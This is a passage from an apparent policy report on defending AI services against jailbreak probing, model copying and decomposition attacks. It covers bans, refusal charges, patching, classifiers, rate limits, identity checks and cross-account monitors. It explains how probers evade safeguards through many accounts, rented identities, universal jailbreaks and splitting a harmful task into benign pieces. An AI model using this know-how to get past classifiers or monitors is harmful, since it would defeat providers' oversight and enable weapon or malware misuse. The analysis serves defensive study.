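If *a* is 0.1, 22 tries give about a 90% chance. On average, (1 − *a*)/*a* = 9 blocks come before the first success. A service that bans an account after three blocks would therefore cost the prober about three accounts. (The exact average is 2.7, because the last account often has a block or two that never lead to a ban.)

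| Pass rate | Tries for a 90% chance of success | Average blocks before a success | Accounts lost, with a ban after three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 9 | About 3 |
| 1% | 230 | 99 | About 33 |
| 0.2% | 1,151 | 499 | About 166 |

The last row uses the rate that OpenAI reported for attempts to recover earlier reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra. The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones aren't. A fixed classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, so a prober who sends near-copies will do worse than the formula suggests, and one who learns from the blocks will do better.

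One success may not be enough either. Anthropic expects that someone using its models to develop a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. At a 10% pass rate, a prober would get about 270 blocks and lose about 90 accounts while obtaining 30 answers. They can avoid most of those losses by finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a dangerous subject, because they then have to search only once.

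All of these account losses depend on the prober using an account until the service bans it. If each try comes from a different account, nine accounts get one block each, the service bans none of them, and only the prober has a record of all nine blocks.

A service can recover the total by sharing blocks across linkable accounts. If it bans the whole group at the third block, a prober with a 10% pass rate has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of succeeding first. With *k* groups of accounts that the service can't connect, the chance rises to

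1 − (1 − *a*)^(3*k*),

which is 92% for eight groups. The service can also look for similar blocked requests across accounts, such as the reused variants in the test by Brown, Bhargav and others.

### Banning accounts for repeated blocks

A low limit on blocks catches probers early, but it also catches busy customers. Suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.05% of innocent requests at random. A customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 1.4% chance of three or more blocks, and one who sends 10,000 has an 88% chance. A lifetime limit of three would eventually ban most heavy users, so the service has to count blocks over a short period or as a share of the account's traffic. Even then, errors won't be spread randomly across customers, because a biology laboratory may trigger the same classifier every week while an accountant never does.

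Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't show how many bans followed repeated blocks.

Banning an account that belongs to a reseller, or to a platform with many customers of its own, can cut off customers who did nothing wrong. Since 20 October 2026, Anthropic has let such businesses label each request with the end customer who sent it (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Anthropic can then restrict that customer instead of the whole business. This should help honest resellers, but a proxy network could invent new labels as easily as it opens new accounts.

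### Charging for blocked requests

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped charging API customers for requests that it refused before the model had written anything, so people probing the model no longer paid for those blocked attempts. On 24 September the company resumed charging for refused requests in three categories: biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

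According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for refusals in some categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and chose categories in which it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for refusals over cyber harm if the model hasn't written anything, so probing is free in the field where Anthropic and Talos have documented most of the misuse. Charging for those refusals would presumably mean billing many security professionals for the classifier's mistakes. Every refusal counts towards the customer's rate limits, whether or not Anthropic charges for it.

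The charge is the normal price of the tokens in the request. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents. The nine blocks in the earlier example cost less than 4 cents in total, which would not deter a determined prober. The charge matters more to someone copying a model on a large scale. A request with a long working history might contain 50,000 tokens, and a million blocked requests of that size would cost $500,000.

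The charge for blocked requests, unlike a ban after three blocks, works without linking accounts, because the total is the same however many accounts share the requests. But it only works if the prober pays it, and with a stolen API key, the key's owner pays instead.

### Patching after a few observed attempts

A patch applies to every account, so a prober can't escape it by switching accounts. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples a provider needs to write a patch. The researchers took six known kinds of jailbreak and gave each defence a small number of successful examples. For each kind, a language model then made 1,000 attempts at writing similar examples. The best-performing defence used the generated examples, together with ordinary requests, to retrain the classifier that screens what users send.

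After a single example of each kind of attack, the success rate of new attempts of the same kind fell by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the classifier hadn't seen fell by 93.6%. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly. Across both tests, the average success rate of attacks was 12% without the artificial examples and about 1.3% when the researchers used all of them. A simpler defence that searched for telltale patterns in the text also worked well on the original attacks, but its performance dropped more than the classifier's on the altered ones.

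The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody designed them to get around the patch. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a provider patches its system may find ways to exploit the process. The experiment also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful attack afterwards. A prober's failed tries can help with this, because the provider can see from a cluster of similar blocked requests what someone is attempting, even if it can't tell who.

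Patching is a good response when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the provider can close the gap before much harm occurs. Peng and colleagues caution against relying on it where one answer could cause serious harm. Patching is also the wrong remedy for a decomposition attack, because it would also block the matched benign requests.

### Two-stage classifiers

A provider can also try to reduce the pass rate before anyone starts probing. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added about 24% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, found one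 universal jailbreak.

The first system checked requests and answers separately, and later testing showed that some attacks got through because neither part looked harmful on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two checks with one classifier that evaluates each answer together with the conversation before it. This made the system harder to fool but took 50% more compute, so they added a first check that uses less compute.

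In the final version, the first stage uses numbers that the model already computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate language model, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block. Because the first stage only passes requests on, it can flag harmless ones without refusing them.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to look for a technique that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a technique as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

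| System | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | Live traffic flagged | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Combined check | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, reading internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost savings are clear, but the last improvement in security is less certain. If the final system had been no better than the separate checks, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The questions, rewards and underlying models also changed between some of the tests.

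No tester found a technique that worked on all eight questions against the final system. No one in the bounty programme found one against the earlier two-stage version either, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's failure to turn up a universal jailbreak therefore partly reflects who took part. British and American government institutes also tested versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report the results.

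Strong classifiers make bans more effective because a prober runs into more blocks. If even a tenth of the 198,000 queries had been blocked, and each account had been banned after three blocks, an outsider would have needed 6,600 accounts to find one weakness.

### Telling users less

Providers can also make each refusal less informative. In an earlier version of Anthropic's interface, refusals came with no explanation. Refusals from current models include the category, such as cyber or biological harm, and a short description. This helps customers whose software accidentally asks for the model's reasoning, because they can find the instruction responsible and remove it. A prober also learns which safeguard blocked the request, but they usually know what subject they asked about and can see that they got no answer. Removing the category would inconvenience honest customers more than it would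 hinder a prober.

To hide a block, the service has to send something that looks like a normal answer. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage deep in the model's 319-page documentation, where Anthropic explained that new measures would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic would not tell users when this happened.

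After an outcry from developers, the company apologised and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted by Willison). Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason.

Like secretly degraded answers to suspected copiers, the hidden safeguard was more likely to mislead honest researchers than to mislead a company able to build a frontier model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety work, is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's classifiers have often flagged harmless requests.

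### Protecting honest testers

Outside researchers who test safeguards behave much like probers. They send many variations of a forbidden request, are blocked repeatedly, and may use several accounts to check whether the results hold up. They can also need far more tries than an attacker. An attacker facing a 10% pass rate can stop after the first success, typically within a couple of dozen tries. A researcher who wants to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard lets through less than 0.1% of attempts needs about 3,000 tries without a success. At 0.4 cents each, those blocks would cost $12, but if accounts were banned after three blocks, the researcher would need 1,000 of them.

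Extending a block from one account to linked accounts makes this worse for researchers who work together. Colleagues at a university may use the same network and payment card, so one person's tests could get the whole group banned. An attacker who carefully keeps accounts separate wouldn't lose them all this way.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend those people's accounts. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies for these protections.

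Companies already give some outsiders special access, but on their own terms. A bug bounty covers the weaknesses the company wants people to look for. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as its general model Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified, for instance through its Cyber Verification Program. An independent researcher may not belong to such an organisation, and permission to use a model doesn't necessarily protect a researcher from being banned for testing it.

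A provider can protect registered testers without giving them dangerous answers. It can leave every classifier on, refund the charges and not count the testers' blocks towards a ban. A prober might enrol under false pretences to get unlimited tries, but they would have to use a verified name, all their blocks would be in one record, and the provider could patch whatever they found.

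## Rate limits, prices and identity checks

When a tester registers under a verified name, every block and every answer goes into one record. Most customers have proved much less about who they are. Providers limit how much each of these customers can send, charge for usage, and increasingly ask for proof of identity before raising the limit or unlocking a sensitive ability. These measures make it more expensive to run many accounts, but whether the expense matters depends on how many accounts a coalition needs.

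### How a rate limit works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. (These tokens are permits to send a request, not pieces of text.) Each customer has an imaginary bucket that holds at most *b* permits and refills at a steady rate *r*. Every request uses up one permit, and the service rejects any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. If *x* permits are left after a request, then after a quiet period of length *t* the bucket holds

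min(*b*, *x* + *rt*).

Over any period of length *T*, a customer can send at most *b* + *rT* requests, where *b* is the bucket size and *r* is the refill rate. The refill rate therefore limits the long-run average, and the bucket size limits the largest burst. If the bucket holds 60 permits and gains one a second, a customer who has been idle can send 60 requests at once, and 120 within the first minute. If the bucket holds only one permit, the long-run average is the same, but requests must be at least a second apart.

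Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a documentation page for customers, describes this method and warns that the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. Google instead resets its daily quotas for Gemini at midnight Pacific time. Because requests vary widely in length, all three large American developers also cap the amount of text per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* adds that a customer sending a million input tokens a minute should increase that rate by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This limit protects the service from sudden load, but thousands of accounts that each send very little would never reach it.

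### What the limit applies to

Each rate limit must also apply to a defined user or group. Applying one limit to a broader group makes it harder for a coalition to multiply its allowance, but forces more unrelated users to share that limit.

| Level | What shares one limit | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Requests sent with the same key | One customer can have many keys |
| Account or project | One user's or one application's requests | One customer can have several |
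| Organisation | All of a customer's users, projects and keys | One coalition can control several organisations |
| Payment method | Every account that the same card pays for | Coalitions use several cards, while a university department may share one |
| Network address | Every device behind the address | Offices and mobile networks put many strangers behind one address |

Anthropic sets limits per organisation and lets customers set lower ones for individual workspaces. OpenAI sets them per organisation and per project, not per user, and Google sets them per project, not per key. Creating another key therefore doesn't raise a customer's limit. None of the three companies publishes limits per card or network address, though Google considers a billing account's total spending when it decides how much a project may use. They may well have unpublished limits too, since publishing a threshold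 makes it easier to evade.

### The number of accounts a campaign needs

Suppose that each account can send *r* queries a day and lasts *L* days before the provider bans it. It then delivers at most *rL* queries, so a campaign of *Q* queries needs about

*N* = *Q* / (*rL*)

accounts. If an account costs *p* and a query costs *c*, the campaign costs

*Np* + *Qc* = *Q* ( *p*/(*rL*) + *c* ).

Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Under an illustrative cap of 1,000 queries per account per day, spread evenly over the day, a campaign of that size would need about 533 accounts if each lasted 30 days, or about 192,000 if each lasted two hours.

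Assuming prices of 10 cents a query and $5 an account, the queries would cost $1.6 million, and the long-lived accounts would add less than $3,000 and the short-lived ones $960,000. The provider can raise the total cost of accounts by lowering the cap or by banning sooner. Halving *r* has the same effect on *N* as halving *L*, but a lower cap restricts every customer, while faster bans affect only the accounts that the provider bans, including those it bans by mistake.

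The two-hour figure holds only if an account gets its allowance gradually. If a new account starts with a full bucket of 1,000 permits, it can send 1,083 queries in its first two hours instead of 83. The campaign then needs about 14,800 accounts, a thirteenth as many. A provider that relies on quick bans should therefore give new accounts a small bucket, whatever their daily rate.

For resellers, *Np* is an ordinary business expense. CNAS reports that CloseAI, a relay service selling access to American models, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. A reseller can spread that cost over all its customers, so a developer who copies a model through a reseller may pay for only a fraction of the accounts that carry the developer's traffic.

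Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows at least 1,000 requests a minute for each class of model, far more than the illustrative cap of 1,000 a day. The tier's monthly spending cap of $500 is much tighter. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so $500 buys 50 million tokens of questions, with nothing left for answers. A customer whose questions averaged 1,000 tokens could therefore send fewer than 1,700 a day, which makes 1,000 a day a roughly realistic figure for what the spending cap allows.

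Even so, it would hardly have affected the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed. Their roughly 24,000 accounts were 45 times as many as the first calculation requires, and each sent only about 667 exchanges in total on average, less than one day's allowance. To restrict an average account active for 30 days, the provider would have needed a cap below 22 exchanges a day, which many paying customers would reach by midday.

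Neither calculation helps against a task that needs only five requests, because one account can send them all without coming near a limit. A coalition that wants to hide the connection between the requests might use five accounts, which would cost $25 at $5 each. Raising the price can't solve this, because the total cost is proportional to the number of accounts. The provider would have to charge $200,000 per account to make five accounts cost a million dollars.

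### Starting new accounts low

A cap can start low and rise as the customer builds a history. If new accounts could send only 100 queries a day in their first month, the copier whose accounts last two hours would need 1.92 million accounts. Established customers wouldn't notice the cap, but it would restrict a company that launches a product in its first week as a customer.

All three developers have some version of this, though they ask for different things before they raise a limit.

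| Developer | Lowest paid tier | Top published tier | How a customer moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500 a month | $200,000 a month | Usage history and good standing |
| OpenAI | $100 a month, after paying $5 | $200,000 a month, after paying $1,000 | Total amount paid |
| Google | Capped at $250 | Capped at $20,000 to over $100,000 | Total amount paid, and time since the first payment |

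Anthropic may also place new organisations in an evaluation tier below those in the table, and says its low starting limits are meant to prevent fraud and abuse. Google requires a wait of 3 days for its middle tier and 30 days for its highest. Waiting periods work well with quick bans, because an account banned after two hours never leaves the lowest tier. A payment requirement alone doesn't have this effect, since a coalition with enough money can meet it on the first day.

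Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud don't get higher rate limits automatically. AWS tells them to ask their Anthropic account representative, who can then ask what the extra capacity is for. This is practical for a modest number of business customers, but not for millions of individuals.

### Deposits

OpenAI and Google require customers to pay before raising their rate limits, but the payments buy use of the service, so someone copying a model loses little if they wanted the answers anyway. A provider that takes a refundable deposit returns it when the customer leaves, but keeps it if it bans the account for abuse.

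A $100 deposit costs an honest customer mostly lost interest, about $5 a year at 5%. Wrongly banning one customer in a thousand would add an average of 10 cents. A copier who lost 192,000 accounts would forfeit $19.2 million. If each account lasted 30 days before being banned, the copier would lose only about $53,000, or 3% of the assumed cost of the queries, so a deposit, like a cap, depends on quick detection. Someone who needed five accounts would risk $500.

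The average loss of 10 cents understates the burden this scheme could place on individual customers. Many students don't have $100 to spare for a deposit, and a customer whom the provider bans by mistake loses all of it. The provider would also earn money from every ban, so customers would have little reason to trust it without an independent appeals process or a rule that forfeited deposits go to someone else.

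### Proving who is behind an account

Identity checks can make accounts harder to acquire in bulk than charging for them does, because an operator must find distinct people or companies to verify them. This works only if the provider limits how many accounts each person or company can verify. Without a limit, an operator could use one passport to verify a thousand accounts.

OpenAI's limit on how many organisations one person can verify seems to have become stricter. When it introduced checks for organisations in 2025, each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). One person could therefore have verified about four a year. In August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* stated that individuals could verify only one account or organisation, and that repeated attempts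 might lead to blocked access.

OpenAI may check the person, the business or both. A person needs an original, physical government ID from a supported country, and sometimes a selfie. A business gives its legal name, address and activities, which OpenAI may check against official registration or tax records. Customers who fail or refuse the check keep the access they already had, so it restricts only particular models and features.

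Anthropic asks for much the same evidence. *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks on people and organisations "for a few use cases". The instructions don't mention a limit on how many accounts one person can verify. Anthropic may compare documents internally, but if it doesn't, the checks would help investigators identify an account's owner but do little to reduce the number of accounts.

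By February, Anthropic had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Special terms for customers with little money or a public purpose can also make accounts cheap for impostors. Stricter checks are reasonable, but most of those who have to pass them are students, researchers and small companies.

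A successful identity check shows only that, at the time of the check, someone presented a document that looked genuine and, if the provider asked for a selfie, a face that matched it. It doesn't show who later uses the account or receives the answers. If a company has 500 employees, each of them can pass honestly. According to CNAS, people who buy from resellers can use purchased credentials instead of their own identity, in which case the provider has verified someone other than its actual customer.

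### Trusted access to sensitive abilities

A provider can ask for much more identification when only a small group of users needs an ability. Security professionals are one example, because finding and testing a weakness looks similar whether someone means to fix it or exploit it. Many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

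OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders models with fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* recommends that most of them start with Blue, the lower of two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. The higher tier, Red, covers authorised attacks on a client's systems and includes models specialised for cybersecurity. It requires separate approval and stronger verification.

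Besides identity, OpenAI considers the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Its eligibility checks for individuals also cover hardware security keys, small devices that a user needs to log in. These keys prevent someone from taking over an approved account with only a stolen password, which ordinary identity checks don't do. They don't stop the approved person from passing on the model's answers.

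OpenAI has made its approval requirements stricter for newer models. Under its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, members with only Blue access get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and need Red approval for fewer refusals. Customers who use the models through Amazon's Bedrock service still need OpenAI's approval, so they can't avoid its vetting by buying through a cloud platform.

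A programme that gives verified members access to dangerous information lets a provider refuse everyone else while turning away fewer legitimate users. If four-fifths of the people with a legitimate need for the information have joined, the provider turns away one in five of them instead of all. Unlike strangers' requests, each member's requests are tied to a verified name, so the provider can judge them together.

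But the programme protects only what the provider refuses to ordinary customers. In a decomposition attack, the attacker has no reason to apply if ordinary customers can get every fragment answered. Copiers have little reason to apply either, since they mostly want coding and general reasoning, which a provider can't reserve for vetted members without giving up most of its business. An approved account is also more valuable to steal. *Request Daybreak Access* says that OpenAI doesn't expect the extra information it collects to prevent all misuse.

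### Limits without names

A service can enforce a limit without knowing who a customer is, as long as it can tell that the customer hasn't exceeded the limit. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s, when David Chaum invented the blind signature. It lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it, much as a person can sign a paper sealed in a carbon-lined envelope by writing on the outside.

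Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues used a related technique in *Privacy Pass* (2018), so that people who had proved to a website that they weren't bots could skip later tests without being tracked. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for it in 2024. One version uses RSA, a widely used signature method. The issuer has a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*, which cancel each other out: raising a number to one power and then the other gives back the original. All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number. Leaving out some safeguards of the real protocol, it works like this:

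1. The user's software picks a random serial number and computes a scrambled version of it, *h*. It also picks a random number *x*, and sends the issuer *h* · *xᵉ*.
2. The issuer checks that this user is entitled to another token, for instance because they have paid and haven't reached today's limit. It raises what it received to the power *d* and returns the result, *hᵈ* · *x*.
3. The software divides by *x*. This leaves *hᵈ*, a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
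4. To make a request, the software shows the service the serial number and *hᵈ*. The service raises *hᵈ* to the power *e*, checks that it gets *h*, and records the serial number so that nobody can spend the token again.

If the issuer gives each verified person 1,000 tokens a day, nobody can send more than 1,000 requests a day with their own tokens. The service learns that the issuer approved the sender, but not who the sender is or which requests came from the same person. The network address or the text of a request may still identify the user. Software for long conversations usually resends the earlier messages with each new one, which links all the requests in a conversation regardless of their tokens.

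For a hosted model, though, the privacy would weaken the other defences. The service couldn't keep a record of which requests came from the same person, so one verified person could ask for all five pieces of a forbidden result and look like five strangers. It also couldn't ban anyone, because a user whose token was refused would have hundreds more. A copying campaign of 16 million queries over 90 days, at 1,000 a day per person, would need only 178 people, because none of them would lose access.

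Later designs bring some of that control back. Tsang and colleagues' *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (2007) describes a scheme in which users prove that they weren't behind any session on a list of banned ones, without revealing which sessions were theirs. The work needed for each proof grows with the length of the list, so the original scheme is a poor fit for a company like Anthropic, which banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year.

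Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in *Personhood credentials* (2024), suit the problem better. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, containing a secret *k* that stays with the user. The user's software computes a pseudonym for each service,

pseudonym = *F*(*k*, name of the service),

where *F* is a function whose output looks random to anyone without *k*. It then proves, again without revealing *k*, that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. The same person always has the same pseudonym at one service and an unrelated one at another. Even if the issuer and the service compared their records, they couldn't connect the pseudonym to a name.

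A provider could then keep one record for each person, apply one limit to it and make bans last, without asking for a passport. But the person's whole history with the provider would sit under one pseudonym, so a single revealing message could attach a name to all of it. If the software included the month when calculating the pseudonym, the history would be split into shorter pieces, but bans would expire with the pseudonym and a patient attacker could ask one question a month. The limit of one credential per person also applies only within each issuer, so someone who qualifies with three issuers could have three pseudonyms at a service that accepts them all.

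### Rented identities

All of these systems, from the passport check to the personhood credential, establish something about the person who enrolled. A coalition can pay real people to enrol and pass on its requests, and the cryptography will still work as designed because each credential belongs to a different person.

Personhood credentials still raise the cost of a large campaign. If the provider permanently bans each person after two hours, the copier in the earlier example has to find 192,000 willing people. People who rely on the model for their own work will want a high price for risking a permanent ban, but people who never use it will sell access for much less. If the provider takes 30 days to ban each person, the copier needs only 533 people, whom a large company could recruit, perhaps even from its own staff.

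The coalition needs at most five people for a task of five requests. They might be friends who don't know what the answers are for. Requiring a new selfie at every login would confirm that the account holder was present, but it wouldn't reveal whether they were typing someone else's question.

### Who pays for the checks

Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI doesn't accept documents from unsupported countries, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital identity cards. OpenAI says that its staff can't manually override a result and that it won't give further details about a decision, though some customers can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still can't get through. Rejection is a bigger obstacle for a freelancer with only their own documents than for a well-funded copier, who can keep trying with other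 people's.

Identity documents collected for these checks can be stolen or leaked. In September 2026, media reports linked IDScan.net, a company that checks identity documents, to a collection of more than 170 million of them offered on a cybercrime forum. Arlazarov recounts in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* that the company confirmed an outsider might have accessed or copied some customer information. Arlazarov runs a firm that sells identity software, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that the industry should redesign its systems. But his other main example, a breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, required no technical flaw. Someone appears to have paid support workers to hand over customers' data, including images of passports.

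Anthropic tries to limit the exposure by leaving the images with Persona, the firm that runs its identity checks, and looking at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it won't use them to train models. This arrangement leaves one fewer copy to steal but makes Persona a more attractive target. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that the announcement worried some users. Their concern is understandable, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a verified account ties those conversations to a legal name that a court could demand.

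The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against know-your-customer rules, which would legally require AI providers to identify their customers. The institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts such checks for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas. It objects to extending them to ordinary use, partly because nobody has a clear way to separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work. It also argues that capable people may avoid the field if they face extra oversight. It would prefer that governments first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices.

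Penalties and enforcement aren't a full substitute for identity checks, because the authorities have to find the offender first, and a reseller's customers are hidden and often abroad. The objection that checks would burden ordinary users is much stronger. A universal passport check would reduce everyone's privacy, and an attacker who needs five answers could still get them through five rented names. The check would help more against a copying campaign, but a provider can get much of that benefit by verifying only customers who want high limits. Few students or casual users would then have to show a document, while a copier would have to either verify its accounts or spread its queries very thinly over a great many of them.

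## Detecting accounts that act together

Someone copying a model can spread queries across so many accounts that the provider has no reason to ban any one of them, so the provider has to look for connections between accounts. Payment records, network data and timing may show that accounts share an operator. The content of their requests, such as repeated similar questions about a narrow subject, may show that they serve one purpose. Both kinds of evidence can also have innocent explanations.

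| | Requests look unrelated | Requests seem to serve one purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts look linked** | An office, or a reseller with many customers | A copying campaign, or a company comparing models |
| **Accounts look unlinked** | Ordinary customers | Students with the same homework, or a careful coalition |

Even in the top right cell, where both kinds of evidence are present, the evidence can establish that accounts are coordinating, but the provider still has to find out why. Khilar's harmless groups of accounts, for example, really were acting together, and all of them ran a standard set of mathematics questions.

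### Signs of a shared operator

Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. It concluded that the operators were load balancing, or spreading work across accounts so that none is overloaded. This lets a campaign send more requests and keep going when an account fails, and it makes each account less conspicuous. But load-balancing software tends to give the accounts' requests similar timing.

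A provider has to compare the timing of accounts' activity with what chance would produce. Suppose two accounts are each active for 36 of the 720 hours in a month. If their owners are strangers who log in at random times, the accounts will overlap for 1.8 hours on average, so an overlap of 30 hours would be striking. If both strangers use the service only during the same 176 office hours, the expected overlap rises to 7.4 hours. A large service will also see some very unlikely matches by chance, because a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. A match with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring by accident in any given pair will turn up about 500 times.

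According to Anthropic, Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because its hundreds of accounts were of different types and used several routes to the model. An account on a cloud platform and an account with the developer may share no payment record or address, even if the same person runs both.

The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI adds signals about how accounts behave. CyberInsider lists automated activity around the clock, accounts shared across several network addresses, business-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions, and coordinated behaviour across different access routes. An account used from many addresses suggests several users. When many accounts use the same address, they may belong to a single operator or to people in a shared office. Each signal also fits some honest customers. For example, a programmer may leave an agent running overnight and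 check on it from home, a train and the office.

### Signs of a shared purpose

According to Anthropic, the hallmarks of copying include repetition, a narrow focus, and the kind of content most valuable for training a model. The company has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find such patterns, including attempts to make Claude write out reasoning that could serve as training data.

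Repetition alone is weak evidence, because much honest traffic comes from software. A company that summarises contracts may send the same instructions a hundred thousand times with a different contract attached, and its requests are also for something narrow and valuable. The provider can more easily distinguish this customer from someone copying the model if the requests come openly from one business account rather than from 500 consumer accounts with invented names. Evidence about who runs the accounts is therefore often the reason to treat such requests as suspicious.

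By contrast, an attacker who is assembling a harmful result may send requests that have little in common. If the accounts also share no payment, network or timing data, the provider has only the content to go on. For example, someone building ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, could separately request code that goes through folders and code that encrypts files. An ordinary comparison of the two requests would give the provider no reason to connect them.

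### Early detectors for image classifiers

Researchers first studied this problem in models that label images. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and Marchal, 2018) proposed a detector that examines a customer's consecutive queries and raises an alarm when their distribution departs from normal use. The detector measures the distances between queries and uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to check how closely those distances follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time often combined real photographs with artificial variations of them, which distorted the curve. Juuti and colleagues reported that the detector caught every earlier extraction attack with no false positives.

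That result depended on which queries the attackers sent. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a later defence, found that PRADA was quite insensitive when the queries were all natural images, even if up to 30% of them came from a different collection. PRADA also analyses each account separately, so a coalition can weaken the signal by dividing its queries among accounts.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a related defence in 2019 against attackers who alter an image little by little until a classifier mislabels it. Their detector stored each customer's recent images and raised an alarm when too many were nearly the same. In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted to such detectors could succeed almost every time. A detector's success against older attacks therefore does not reliably predict how it will perform once attackers know it exists.

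### A monitor that groups requests as they arrive

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built for AI agents compares sessions from all accounts, and does it quickly enough to refuse a request before the agent acts on it. For each new request, it works like this:

1. **Score.** An ordinary stateless monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
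2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of similar sessions. It adds the session to the nearest cluster and adjusts the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious sessions, without duplicates and with the highest scores first.
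5. **Escalate.** If the request scores high, or enough suspicion has built up in the cluster, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related sessions and decides whether to allow it.

The accumulation step combines weak signals from several sessions. It triggers a review when the *k* highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold and each reaches a minimum. If *k* is 3, the threshold is 1 and the minimum is 0.3, three sessions that each score 0.4 would trigger a review, though none would attract attention alone. The reviewing model has instructions to give more weight to related steps in different sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions a vulnerability.

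Comparing a new request with all *N* earlier transcripts would take work proportional to *dN*, where *d* is the length of an embedding. Regrouping everything from scratch would take *dN*². By comparing the request with only the *M* cluster centres, Brown and colleagues reduce the cost per request to

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*.

The first term is the ordinary monitor's score, which doesn't depend on the length of the history. The second covers comparing the request with the centres and sorting the results. *C* is the cost of the reviewing model, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise. Few requests need a review, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay, while the rest waits noticeably longer.

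### How much the grouping helped

In the test attack, a model delegated parts of hard security-competition tasks to a stronger model in separate conversations. It solved 37–40% of the tasks this way, but couldn't solve any of them alone. Brown and colleagues mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many innocent ones, taken from records of coding agents and web tasks. They ran 50 attacks and resampled the innocent traffic five times. Both the stateful monitor and the standard one used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, to judge requests.

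| Innocent conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
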